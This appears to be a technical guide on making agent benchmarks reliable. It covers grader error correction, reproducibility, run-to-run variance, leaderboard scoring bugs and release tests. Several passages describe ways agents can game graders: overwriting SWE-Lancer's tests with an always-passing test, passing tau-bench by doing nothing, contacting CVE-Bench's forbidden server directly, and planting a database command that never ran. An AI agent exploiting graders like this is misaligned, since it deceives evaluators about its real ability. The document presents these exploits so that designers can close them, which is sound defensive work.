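| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 70% |

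DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third. It had originally led Qwen3.7-Plus by only 0.3 points, too little to mean anything, but after the correction it trailed by 8.8. According to the formula, if both agents had a false-pass rate of 92%, the grader would shrink the gap between them to 8% of its true size, or about 0.7 points. Their actual rates differed by about three points, which was enough to reverse the order. Chen used 30 retail tasks and one provider for all four agents, so the corrected order may not hold elsewhere. A simple precaution is to run the grader only on a copy of the final state.

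### Correcting a score for known errors

If the designer knows a and b, the formula can run backward:

p = (observed score − a) / (1 − a − b).

For an observed score of 56%, the corrected score is (0.56 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for model judges and estimates the two rates from a set of attempts that people have also labeled.

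The correction works poorly for a weak grader. For the GPT-4.1 mini judge in Im's study, 1 − a − b is about 0.05, so a one-point error in the observed score becomes an error of about 20 points in the corrected score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and points out that using the same estimates of a and b for several models assumes the grader makes errors at the same rates on all of them. When the rates differ between agents, this correction would leave the ranking unchanged and wrong.

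Estimating the rates separately for each agent avoids that assumption but requires many more labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) tried this for a difference between two experimental conditions, with 48 labeled examples for each. The correction reduced the difference from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, but the 95% interval around the corrected figure ran from −14.6 to 19.7, too wide to show which condition was better. If the budget allows, having a reliable rater label the attempts being compared is more informative. Fixing the grader is better still, because the recorded attempts can then be regraded without rerunning the agents.

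## Making runs and scores repeatable

A task can break a month after release without anyone editing it. The coupon may expire, a software update may change the search results, or the model that plays the user may start ending conversations early. The stored answer is still A + D at 900, but agents now face a different task.

### What has to stay fixed

| What to fix | How it could slip in the shop | How the slip shows |
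|---|---|---|
| Data | Jacket A rises from 520 to 560 | Every agent starts to fail the task, and so does the reference solution |
| Clock | The coupon expires on July 31, and the shop uses today's date | Scores drop on August 1 |
| Random seeds | The shop draws new ratings for each attempt, and D sometimes falls below the minimum | Two fresh copies differ before the agent does anything |
| Software versions | An update changes how the checkout rounds prices | Saved calls that used to pass now fail on replay |
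| Tool responses | A live search service returns an error when it is busy | The same call succeeds a minute later |
| Reset between tasks | The coupon from the last attempt is still marked as used | The task passes when run alone and fails after another task |
| Simulated user's replies | A model plays the user and sometimes asks for a waterproof jacket | The same question from the agent gets different replies |

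Checking a hash of each task's initial data, which is a short code computed from that data, catches several of these slips. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark on diagnosing agents' failures, stores a hash with each task and does not score the task if the generator no longer reproduces the same data.

Software needs the same treatment. Many benchmarks distribute their environment as a container image, a package that holds the programs and their settings. The harness should load this image by its digest, which is computed from the contents and changes whenever they do. An image's tag is a label that its owner can move to a newer image. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The causes included changes in outside dependencies, faulty instructions and faulty graders. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up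 to 12 percentage points, though their ranking hardly changed.

Faults in live tools can look like the agent's mistakes. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of silent failures in commercial data services, describes a vendor that returns the error code for an invalid request when requests arrive too often. The researchers waited four seconds between requests and repeated every call that returned this error, because a truly invalid call fails every time.

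Timing can affect scores too. If the shop takes a quarter of a second to save a cart and the grader reads it immediately, a correct attempt fails. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) tests for this by replaying identical tool calls while varying the delay before the service saves each change. Slow hardware can also make an agent run out of time. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the developers ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores.

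The simulated user is the hardest part to keep the same between runs. A scripted user always gives the same reply to the same question, but it can answer only the questions its author foresaw. A model can answer any question, but its wording varies and it may add or leave out a requirement. A compromise is to keep the facts, such as the shoe size and the minimum rating, in a script and use the model only to phrase them.

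### MobilityBench's recorded map service

Some benchmarks depend on services that the benchmark designers don't control. *MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requests that people made to Amap, a Chinese map and navigation service. In one example, the user asks whether there is a traffic jam on a certain avenue right now. The right answer changes by the hour, so two agents tested on different days would need different answer keys.

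Song and colleagues solve this with a replay sandbox, a program that stands in for the map service.

1. For each of 11 kinds of request, experts define the shortest sequence of tool calls that resolves it.
2. A program runs those calls on the live service. It derives the ground truth from the responses and saves the responses themselves.
3. During a test, the sandbox intercepts every call the agent makes. It converts coordinates and times to a standard form and looks for a saved response to the same call.
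4. If there is none, it tries a similar place name or the nearest saved coordinates, up to a maximum distance.
5. If that fails too, or if the call has missing or invalid arguments, the sandbox records a tool-use failure.

The agent's evidence and the answer key therefore come from the same moment, and every agent sees the same traffic. The sandbox looks up each response by the call's arguments, not by its place in the sequence. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) explains why this matters for agents. If the shop replayed its responses in the recorded order, an agent that searched for shoes first would receive the first recorded response, a list of jackets.

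### Valid calls that nobody recorded

Suppose a user asks for a route to the airport and the reference calls cover only the subway. A careful agent may also look up the driving time. The sandbox has no response to that call, so it counts a failure against the agent even though the call is sensible.

Approximate matching reduces such failures but can return wrong information. Two points 50 meters apart can lie on opposite sides of a highway and have very different routes to the same place. Song and colleagues report that 94.5% to 98.7% of calls had valid arguments, depending on the agent, but they don't report how many valid calls lacked a recording. The sandbox may therefore have caused some of the failures behind the best score in their main test, 69.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in February 2026.

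*Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar simulator, which replays calls to 993 real tools. The paper reports 124,765 calls by the small model Qwen3-4B and 15 further-trained versions of it.

| What the simulator did | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Returned the saved response to an identical call | 33.1% |
| Returned a saved response after a model judged the calls equivalent | 18.4% |
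| Had a model write a response based on similar saved ones | 13.8% |
| Returned an error | 34.7% |

Lu and colleagues argue that valid calls seldom get these errors. In failed attempts, 66.8% of calls differed greatly from the recorded ones, while in successful attempts about 24% differed at all. This is weak evidence, because an agent that makes a valid but unrecorded call gets an error and may fail as a result, which adds an unusual call to the failed attempts. Sending a sample of the rejected calls to the live tools would show how many were valid.

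When a call has no recording, *GroupTravelBench* (2026) has a model write the response from the eight most similar saved ones. It logs these invented responses in a separate file so that researchers can later fetch the real ones. This keeps invented responses out of the recordings, but the agent may still act on an invented price, and a response fetched months later comes from a different day than the rest. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, stops the replay at the first call without a recording. This works for checking the reference solution but would end many legitimate attempts by agents.

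A designer can avoid much of the problem by having several different agents try the tasks during recording and saving the responses to their calls too. If a later call still has no saved response, the harness can mark the attempt as undecided and report how often this happened.

Recordings work best for tools that only look things up. Once an agent can change something, a tool's correct response depends on what the agent did before. For example, the contents of a cart depend on which products the agent has added. The shop therefore needs a working simulation, which can respond to any sequence of calls.

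### Why the same agent gets different scores

An agent varies between runs partly because of rounding and batching, which affect a hosted model even at temperature zero. The differences start with single tokens, each a word or part of one. The model computes a number for every possible next token and picks the token with the highest number. Because of rounding, the order in which the computer does the additions affects these numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6.

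A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the batch size depends on how busy the server is and can change the order in which numbers are added. When two tokens are almost tied, the resulting difference in the last digit can decide which one the model writes. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random choice among tokens.

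*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software from the company Thinking Machines Lab that solves the problem by performing the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. With this software, the model Qwen3-8B gave identical output in 1,000 runs, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. A researcher who runs an open model can accept that slowdown, but someone who uses a hosted model usually doesn't have the option.

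Bjarnason and colleagues show that one token can change whether an agent fixes a bug. In two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on the same bug, the first 93 tokens are identical, then one run continues with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The "search" run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the "check" run searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model earned 0.80 on an expense-report task in one run and 0.10 in another.

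### How precise a score is

If an agent passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If an agent passes 25% of 300 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.25 × 0.75/300) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 20% to 30%.

The formula assumes that each task gets one pass or fail, that the tasks are a random sample of the work the benchmark represents, and that their results are independent. Generated tasks often violate the last assumption. ERP-Bench has 300 tasks but only 29 workflow patterns. If an agent passed or failed all the tasks of a pattern together, the benchmark would hold only 29 independent results, and the standard error at a score of 25% would be about 8 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found a nearly as large effect on two popular benchmarks, where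 accounting for groups of related questions could make the standard error more than three times as large.

Rerunning the benchmark measures something else, because the tasks stay the same. An agent that always passes the same 75 tasks and always fails the other 225 scores 25% every time. Its standard error is still 2.5 points, since another 300 tasks might have suited it better or worse. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of passing task i, and the results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation between reruns is

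√(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n).

This is never larger than the standard error above. The two are equal only if every task has the same chance of success.

*SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs with GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. They averaged 17.94%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points, compared with a standard error of 2.2. The 0.49 is probably too low, and the six runs seem to have been close together partly by luck. Subtracting the average score from the share of tasks solved at least once in two tries, 23.89%, gives an average pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) of about 0.06, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

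Detecting a real difference of d points between two agents on the same tasks takes roughly 16(s/d)² runs per agent, where s is the standard deviation of an agent's score across reruns. That many runs gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Bjarnason and colleagues observed a median s of 1.5 points. With that s, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

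Repeating each task more times doesn't make up for having few tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks and requires at least five tries at each. At a score of 65%, the standard error is 2.3 points if all 445 tries are treated as independent, but it would be 5.1 points if the tries at each task always had the same result. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, grouped the tries by task and found that 24 of 25 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart. Ranks 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%.

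Comparing two agents task by task is more precise than comparing their totals, because both face the same easy and hard tasks. Suppose that on 300 tasks, agent A passes 30 that agent B fails, and B passes 15 that A fails. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2. If both scores were near 25%, each with a standard error of 2.5 points, treating them as independent would give the difference a standard error of 3.5.

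### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

The spread can be much larger when the grader varies as well. For their audit of 496 verdicts, Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran the agent MiniMax-M2.7 on LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times under identical settings. The scores, published in July 2026, ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

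The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, grades each attempt against a list of key points that it draws from the instruction. This list can change between runs, so the same attempt can pass in one run and fail in another. The benchmark includes human-written steps but uses them only if the model fails to produce a list.

The standard error for 69.4% on 95 tasks is 4.7 points, so 5.4 points is more than reruns should produce if the verdicts are independent. With 23 runs, the excess could be chance, or something could have changed many verdicts in the same run, such as an outage in a tool that several tasks need.

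The 5.4 points include variation from both the agent and the judge. Vaghasiya and colleagues note that regrading saved trajectories several times would isolate the judge's part. A full test could have three steps.

1. Grade one run's trajectories many times with the same key points. Any variation comes from the judge's verdicts.
2. Grade them again, with new key points each time. The additional variation comes from the key points.
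3. Grade all 23 runs with one fixed list of key points per task. Any variation beyond that in the first step comes from the agent.

When sources of variation are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up. If regrading one run with new key points gave a standard deviation of 3 points, the agent's share would be √(5.4² − 3²), or about 4.5 points. This estimate doesn't require running the agent again.

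### Scoring code that reordered a leaderboard

Regrading also exposes errors that recur in every run. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed scores from the public records of Princeton HAL and τ²-bench without running any agents.

HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two harnesses. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, and Generalist was meant for any task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling, which suggested that using a general harness lowers accuracy a lot.

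The grader had scored only 51% of Generalist's attempts, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's. The grader runs when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation or when the simulated user replies with a stop signal. Generalist often finished its work, sent one last message and exited before the user could reply, so the benchmark recorded those attempts as failures without grading them.

Liu graded the missing attempts by the benchmark's own rule, and Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, tying it with Tool-Calling. With GPT-5, for example, Generalist rose from 34% to 43%, against 44% for Tool-Calling. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. τ-bench passes these whenever the database is unchanged, so some of the passes may be undeserved. The evidence is firmer for tasks that require a change to the database, where the score rose from 28% to 33% and all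 23 newly passed attempts contained the required change.

A different error affected the recorded trajectories. When τ-bench's grader runs the reference solution in the agent's environment, it adds those calls to the list of the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's calls in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the complete reference solution. Researchers who study these records or train models on them are therefore working partly with the grader's calls. Cutting off the end of each record isn't enough to remove those calls, because they are sometimes in the middle. Liu's first count missed 73 attempts for that reason.

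HAL's harness also counted each model call twice in 70 of 134 runs, so a Claude Opus 4.1 run that cost $74.99 was listed at $149.98. Because the other runs were counted correctly, the error distorted cost comparisons.

New grader versions moved scores on τ²-bench, where Liu regraded saved trajectories.

| Tasks | What changed in the grader | Effect on saved trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Announced corrections | Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
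| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 verdicts flipped, and models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points |
| Telecom | The program misread the type of four files and left out the user's tools | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking corrections were legitimate, and the developers published the scores from before and after them. A bug caused the telecom result. The program issued warnings about individual calls but still printed a normal-looking final score.

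Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards, since many benchmarks replay a reference solution or grade a conversation only after it ends. That is plausible, but two leaderboards are too few to show how common the errors are.

### What to publish with a score

Papers often omit the details readers need to check for such errors. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After spending an afternoon with both reports and the code, they still couldn't tell which to cite.

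Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each describes the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the causes of failure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models or the digest of a container image. One person scored the papers in a single pass, and a low score means that information is missing, not that the research was careless. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest having the harness write these details to a file after every run, which takes almost no effort once set up.

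Four of Liu's proposals belong in that file or next to the score.

- The graded fraction is the share of attempts that reached the grader. A table entry of "30% passed, 51% graded" would have warned readers about Generalist. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents, and none reported its failed or skipped runs.
- Each recorded action needs a label that names its source, which can be the agent, the simulated user or the grader. Running the grader on a copy of the environment also keeps its calls out of the agent's record.
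- Each score needs the exact versions of the grader and the task data that produced it.
- After regrading, the developers should publish every verdict that changed. The program should stop without a score if too many replayed calls return something different from the original run.

The file should also include the run date if the model is hosted, because providers sometimes serve a new model under an old name. If the benchmark uses recorded tool responses, the file should include the share of tool calls that had no recorded response.

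HAL's maintainers confirmed all three errors Liu reported and added notes to the leaderboard within five weeks. The old scores and records remain unchanged, and someone who downloaded them earlier won't see the notes. Liu therefore recommends storing a list of known errors in the dataset, with the affected records and the rule for correcting them.

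## Testing the benchmark before release

Before releasing a benchmark, a designer can test the finished tasks by grading attempts whose correct verdict is known. The table lists five such tests, ordered from least to most work.

| Test | Required result | Fault that any other result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | It fails every task | The starting state already satisfies the grader |
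| A replay of the reference solution | It passes every task | The environment, reference solution and grader disagree |
| Plausible wrong solutions | All fail | The grader omits a check or tolerates too much |
| Different but valid solutions | All pass | The grader demands details that the instruction doesn't |
| A comparison of agents' valid results with the certified optimum | None is better | The stored answer is wrong, or the grader omits a requirement |

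A script can run the first two tests on every task without calling a language model. Someone has to write or generate the wrong and alternative solutions, and the last test needs attempts by real agents.

For the shop, the expected verdicts fit in a short table.

| Cart | Total | Expected verdict | A grader that would get it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | Fail | One that accepts any total up to 900 |
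| A + D | 900 | Pass | One that reads the total before the shop has saved the coupon |
| D + A | 900 | Pass | One that compares carts as ordered lists |
| A + C | 970 | Fail | One that checks ratings and categories but not cost |
| B + C | 950 | Fail | One that allows a 10% difference in the total |

### The agent that did nothing and scored 38%

Zhu and colleagues tested τ-bench with an agent that ends every conversation immediately. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for a GPT-4o agent in 2024. It passed tasks in which the user asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket. On those tasks, the right response leaves the database unchanged, so the grader passed any agent that changed nothing.

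UIUC Kang Lab announces a patch that removes these passes in the code repository for its *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. Zhang and colleagues found the weakness again in some airline tasks of the successor, τ²-Bench.

Several kinds of useless agent are worth trying, including one that stays silent and one that claims to have finished. Chen adds an agent that recites the required text without making the required changes. Zhu and colleagues also tried one that prints the whole database, and it scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

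A more aggressive version attacks the grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's computer, but anyone could list and overwrite the files without the password. An agent that replaced the tests with one that always passes would score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

### When a replay fails

A failed replay usually means that two parts of the task are inconsistent, but the computer running it can also cause the failure. When Zhang and colleagues ran the reference scripts for 66 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, 22 failed their own tests, 10 produced no verdict and one environment didn't build. The researchers attributed these problems to their own setup and excluded those tasks. A designer should therefore replay the reference solutions on at least one computer that wasn't used to build the tasks, since other people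 will have to run them too.

### Plausible wrong solutions

A program can make wrong solutions from the reference solution by removing a step or changing a value slightly. In the shop, leaving out the coupon call gives A + D at 1,000, which the grader must reject. Wrong solutions can also come from the answer script's list of carts. The second-best cart, B + C, tests whether the grader's tolerance is smaller than the margin.

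Zhang and colleagues tested the hand-written graders of DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, by removing one block of changes at a time from each reference solution. They considered these graders the strongest they examined, but on 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks.

Removing part of a solution doesn't always make it wrong, though, so someone has to check each surprising verdict before concluding that the grader is at fault. When the researchers removed single lines, the graders accepted a shortened solution on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of these the missing line was only a comment or documentation. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the graders accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions, and a manual review found that 34 of those still met every requirement.

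The designer can also test the test cases by deleting one check from the grader and seeing whether any verdict changes. If the shop's grader stopped checking ratings, all five verdicts in the table above would stay the same, because all four products are rated well enough. The table needs another cart that breaks only the rating rule, such as D plus a poorly rated jacket E at 520, which also costs 900. Every check in the grader needs an attempt that fails only that check.

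Chen applied the same idea to τ-bench-style graders by planting seven kinds of defects in them. The tests caught 54 of the 57 cases, including at least one of each kind, and raised no false alarms on the repaired grader. Chen chose the defects, so the tests may do worse on defects that nobody has thought of.

### Solutions that look different

Slight but valid variations on the reference solution, such as adding the shoes before the jacket or making an extra search, are easy to generate. They are a weak test, though, because agents differ from the reference solution in ways that the designer didn't foresee. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, no τ²-Bench task rejected a variation of this kind. But experts who reviewed a real agent's attempts for Vaghasiya and colleagues found eight false fails in the same benchmark.

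Having another person or several agents solve the task without seeing the reference is a better test than running the reference program through the grader, which shows only that the two agree. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that revive old software, shows why this matters. Its audit found 28 grader defects, of which 24 rejected correct work and only 2 accepted incorrect work.

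The study therefore added a test of whether the required accuracy is achievable. The test solves each case using the method given in the specification and records the error. If that error exceeds the grader's tolerance, an agent that follows the specification will fail.

### ERP-Bench's results

Rana and Ivanov ran three of the five tests on all 300 ERP-Bench tasks. An agent that did nothing passed none of the tasks, and a replay of the reference solution earned full marks on every task. None of the 16,159 agent attempts both met all the constraints and beat the certified optimum. They also had a language model read all the parts of each task and flag disagreements between them.

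Only about a quarter of the 16,159 attempts, roughly 3,900, test the optimum, because an attempt can beat it only if the grader accepts that it met every constraint. The checks also don't include deliberately wrong solutions, so the results provide little evidence of how the grader treats work that falls between an empty submission and the reference solution.

The tests can also miss a mistake that the answer and the grader share. Suppose the shop's answer script leaves out the coupon and stores A + C, at 970, as the best cart. The empty cart fails, and the replay of A + C passes, as does C + A. A + D and B + C, which cost more by the script's calculation, both fail. Every test gives the result the designer expects even though the stored answer is wrong.

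Only the comparison with the optimum can expose this, and only if an agent applies the coupon and gets A + D for 900. Even then, the harness has to check for results cheaper than the optimum, because a grader that compares only the products will mark the agent as failed. If the checkout ignores the coupon as well, no agent can pay less than 970 and all five tests give the expected results.

A replay can also pass when the environment is at fault, as with the unsaved changes that Bellibatlu and colleagues found in MedAgentBench.

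### Pilot runs

In a pilot run, several different agents try every task a few times before release. The designer uses unusual patterns in the results to decide which tasks to examine first.

| Pattern | Likely fault | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent fails an easy task | The task is impossible or the grader is too strict | The tools, the call limit and the rejected results |
| Agents agree with one another but not with the stored answer | The answer is wrong or the instruction is ambiguous | The answer script and the wording |
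| Every agent passes a hard task | There is a shortcut | How the agents passed |
| An agent passes hard tasks but fails easy ones | The hard tasks have a shortcut | Trajectories from both groups |

Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut this way in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. For one type of attack, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers became suspicious. They found that the agents could contact the server directly because it was on the same network. Blocking that route reduced success rates by 10%.

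If every agent fails a task, the designer can investigate it in four steps.

1. Replay the reference solution with the agent's tools and permissions. If it fails, the environment or the grader needs fixing.
2. Compare the agents' results. If agents that worked separately reached the same result, the stored answer may be wrong.
3. Find out where each attempt ended. A tool error or the call limit may have stopped an agent that was on the right track.
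4. Give an agent the stored answer and ask it to carry it out. If it still fails, the problem probably lies in the tools or the grader. If it passes, the difficulty lies in finding the answer, and the designer still has to check that the instruction and the environment contain enough information.

Tasks that models repeatedly fail are a good place to look for faults in a benchmark. Useful Machines reports that OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. OpenAI found material problems with the tests or task descriptions in 59.4% of them. That figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks the model struggled with.

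In a few fields, an agent can prove that a task is broken. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can write software and formally prove that it meets its specification. An agent may instead submit a computer-checked proof that no program can satisfy the specification, or that the reference program violates it. The developers used such proofs to correct the benchmark while building it.

A designer shouldn't delete a task only because every agent failed it. That would remove the hardest valid tasks along with the broken ones and leave a benchmark fitted to the agents in the pilot run.

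### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues drew on their experience and earlier reports of benchmark faults to write a checklist. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 43 items: 20 on outcome validity, 10 on task validity and 13 on reporting. The table lists those most relevant to release tests, with the number of benchmarks that satisfied each in the paper's detailed assessments. Three of the items apply only to benchmarks that grade the final state.

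| Item | Benchmarks that satisfied it |
|---|---|
| Someone has verified the ground truth | 8 of 10 |
| Someone has verified that each task is solvable | 8 of 10 |
| An automatic solver can complete every task | 6 of 10 |
| Agents can't pass by exploiting a weakness in the implementation | 8 of 10 |
| The grader accepts every final state that counts as success | 3 of 3 |
| The grader also checks for unrelated changes | 1 of 3 |
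| A trivial change to the state can't pass | 2 of 3 |
| The paper reports statistical uncertainty | 1 of 10 |
| The paper reports the score of a trivial agent | 1 of 10 |

Seven of the ten benchmarks failed at least one item on task validity, and seven failed at least one on outcome validity. Only Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, satisfied every applicable item in both groups. All ten had gaps in their reporting.

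These counts give equal weight to very different faults. SWE-Lancer failed on task validity because agents could overwrite its tests. MLE-bench, which covers machine-learning competitions, failed only because its prompt doesn't state the versions of tools such as Python.

A benchmark can also pass a checklist item when its tasks are wrong. τ-bench passed all ten items on task validity. It got credit for verified answers and solvable tasks because its paper describes manual checks, yet Princeton HAL lists known faults in nearly half of the airline tasks. The assessment counted the do-nothing problem under outcome validity, so it did not affect these ten items. A designer should treat each item as a test to run and publish the result. If τ-bench's developers had reported a trivial agent's score, they would have seen the 38%.

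The checklist is most useful while a benchmark is still under development. Applying it to CVE-Bench removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. Most of the overestimate came from a grader meant to detect attacks that make a database pause. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by including the command somewhere it never ran.

### BenchGuard

Many faults are visible only when someone compares the parts of a task, as with the wrong file name and the drug notation in ScienceAgentBench. BenchGuard, the auditing tool by Tu and colleagues, puts the instruction, reference program, grader and environment settings into one prompt and has a language model compare them in six steps.

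1. Work out what the instruction asks for.
2. Check whether the reference program computes it.
3. Check whether the grader measures it and accepts every valid form of the result.
4. Look for missing, contradictory or impossible requirements.
5. Look for missing software, wrong file paths and similar problems in the environment.
6. Combine reports that a single fix would resolve, and write up the rest with the lines of code that support them.

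Each report also has a severity level and a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the model leaves out reports scored below 0.3. The scores are the model's estimates, and nobody has calibrated them against real defects.

Working from the task files alone, Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 defects that ScienceAgentBench's creators confirmed, and each of the other four models found 7. Together the five models found 11, and they found all 12 when they could also read programs that agents had written for the tasks. But Tu and colleagues discovered these defects through their own auditing, so the results don't show what share of all defects BenchGuard can find.

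BIXBench is a more independent test, because the 24 issues in its 50 reviewed tasks come from experts' revisions. Together, the five models matched 20 of these issues exactly (83.3%), while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched 13. The audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. A language model was used to match reports to issues, and the total fell to 19 or 17 when other models were used.

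The number of false alarms is much less certain. The five models produced 383 reports on the 50 tasks, counting duplicates between models, and 272 of them didn't even partly match any expert revision. Some of the 272 may describe real defects that the experts missed, so the share of false alarms could be anywhere from very low to about 71%.

Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 reports. They considered 24 strong evidence of a contradiction, and these concerned five tasks. Another 44 suggested clarifications that wouldn't affect scores. The remaining 204 included general complaints about graders, objections to defensible scientific choices and requests for information that agents already had. By this count, more than half the reports were of little use. But the researchers were judging their own tool, and they describe the five tasks as possible defects, not confirmed ones.

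The ScienceAgentBench results also leave the false-alarm rate unknown, because the published match rates cover only the 12 tasks with confirmed defects and omit any false alarms on the other 90. To measure that rate, independent experts would have to judge a random sample of all the reports without knowing which ones matched an earlier revision.

Running an attempt that tests for a suspected fault gives a clearer answer than asking another reader about it. When Zhang and colleagues audited the graders in Agents' Last Exam, their model produced 723 reports of suspected faults. A second model tried to refute each one, and 158 survived. The researchers ran attempts to test 70 of those. Of these, 36 confirmed the fault, 2 disproved it, and 1 failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't earn full marks in the researchers' setup.

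An audit like BenchGuard's is worth running before release even if most of its reports are useless, because sorting through all the unmatched BIXBench reports took less than an hour. But a designer shouldn't edit tasks automatically based on the reports, or quote the number of reports as the number of defects.

### What survived in SWE-Bench Pro

Faults can survive careful human review. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks and discarded 68.3%, and the final 500 came from the rest. Zhang and colleagues cite a later study that found 26 of those 500 still accepted wrong solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro instead.

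Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. An automated filter had checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
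|---|---|---|
| Agents that could run the code, with a researcher's final judgment | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

The faults fell into four categories. Some tests demanded details that the instruction didn't mention, and some instructions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. Other tests were too weak to catch incomplete work, and some instructions pointed to the wrong behavior. The reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents chose in 4.1%.

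Both percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither review examined them, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. But a few of the judgments may be too harsh, since the two reviews differed by 49 tasks.

Leading models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. A broken task can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. Weak tests accept incomplete work, and a model may pass an unfair test by guessing or remembering the detail it requires.

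### How many tasks to check by hand

Reviewing a random sample can show whether a benchmark has a serious problem. If a share p of the tasks is defective, the probability that n randomly chosen tasks are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest defect rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a reviewer finds no defects in 60 tasks, the defect rate is probably below about 3/60, or 5%. With 30 clean tasks, the limit is 3/30, or 10%. If the reviewer finds one defect, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7, so one defect in 60 tasks gives a limit of about 8%.

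A small sample is enough to reveal a very faulty benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a random sample of ten will include at least one broken task about 97% of the time.

The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every defect in the sample. If the reviewer catches only half, the limit doubles, and the defect rate could still be as high as 10% after 60 apparently clean tasks. The reviewer should therefore run the tests and read the code, not just check whether the instruction sounds reasonable.

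The designer must also select the tasks at random, because examples chosen for a paper, or tasks that agents find easy, are poor evidence about the rest. For a generated benchmark, the sample should include at least one task from every pattern. If one pattern accounts for 10 of 300 tasks and all 10 are wrong, a purely random sample of 60 tasks would miss that pattern about 10% of the time.

### Repairing a fault

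When a test finds a defect in a generated task, the designer should fix the generator or template, not just that task, then regenerate every affected task and rerun all the release tests. The designer should also keep the attempt that exposed the defect in the test set so that a later edit can't bring the defect back unnoticed.

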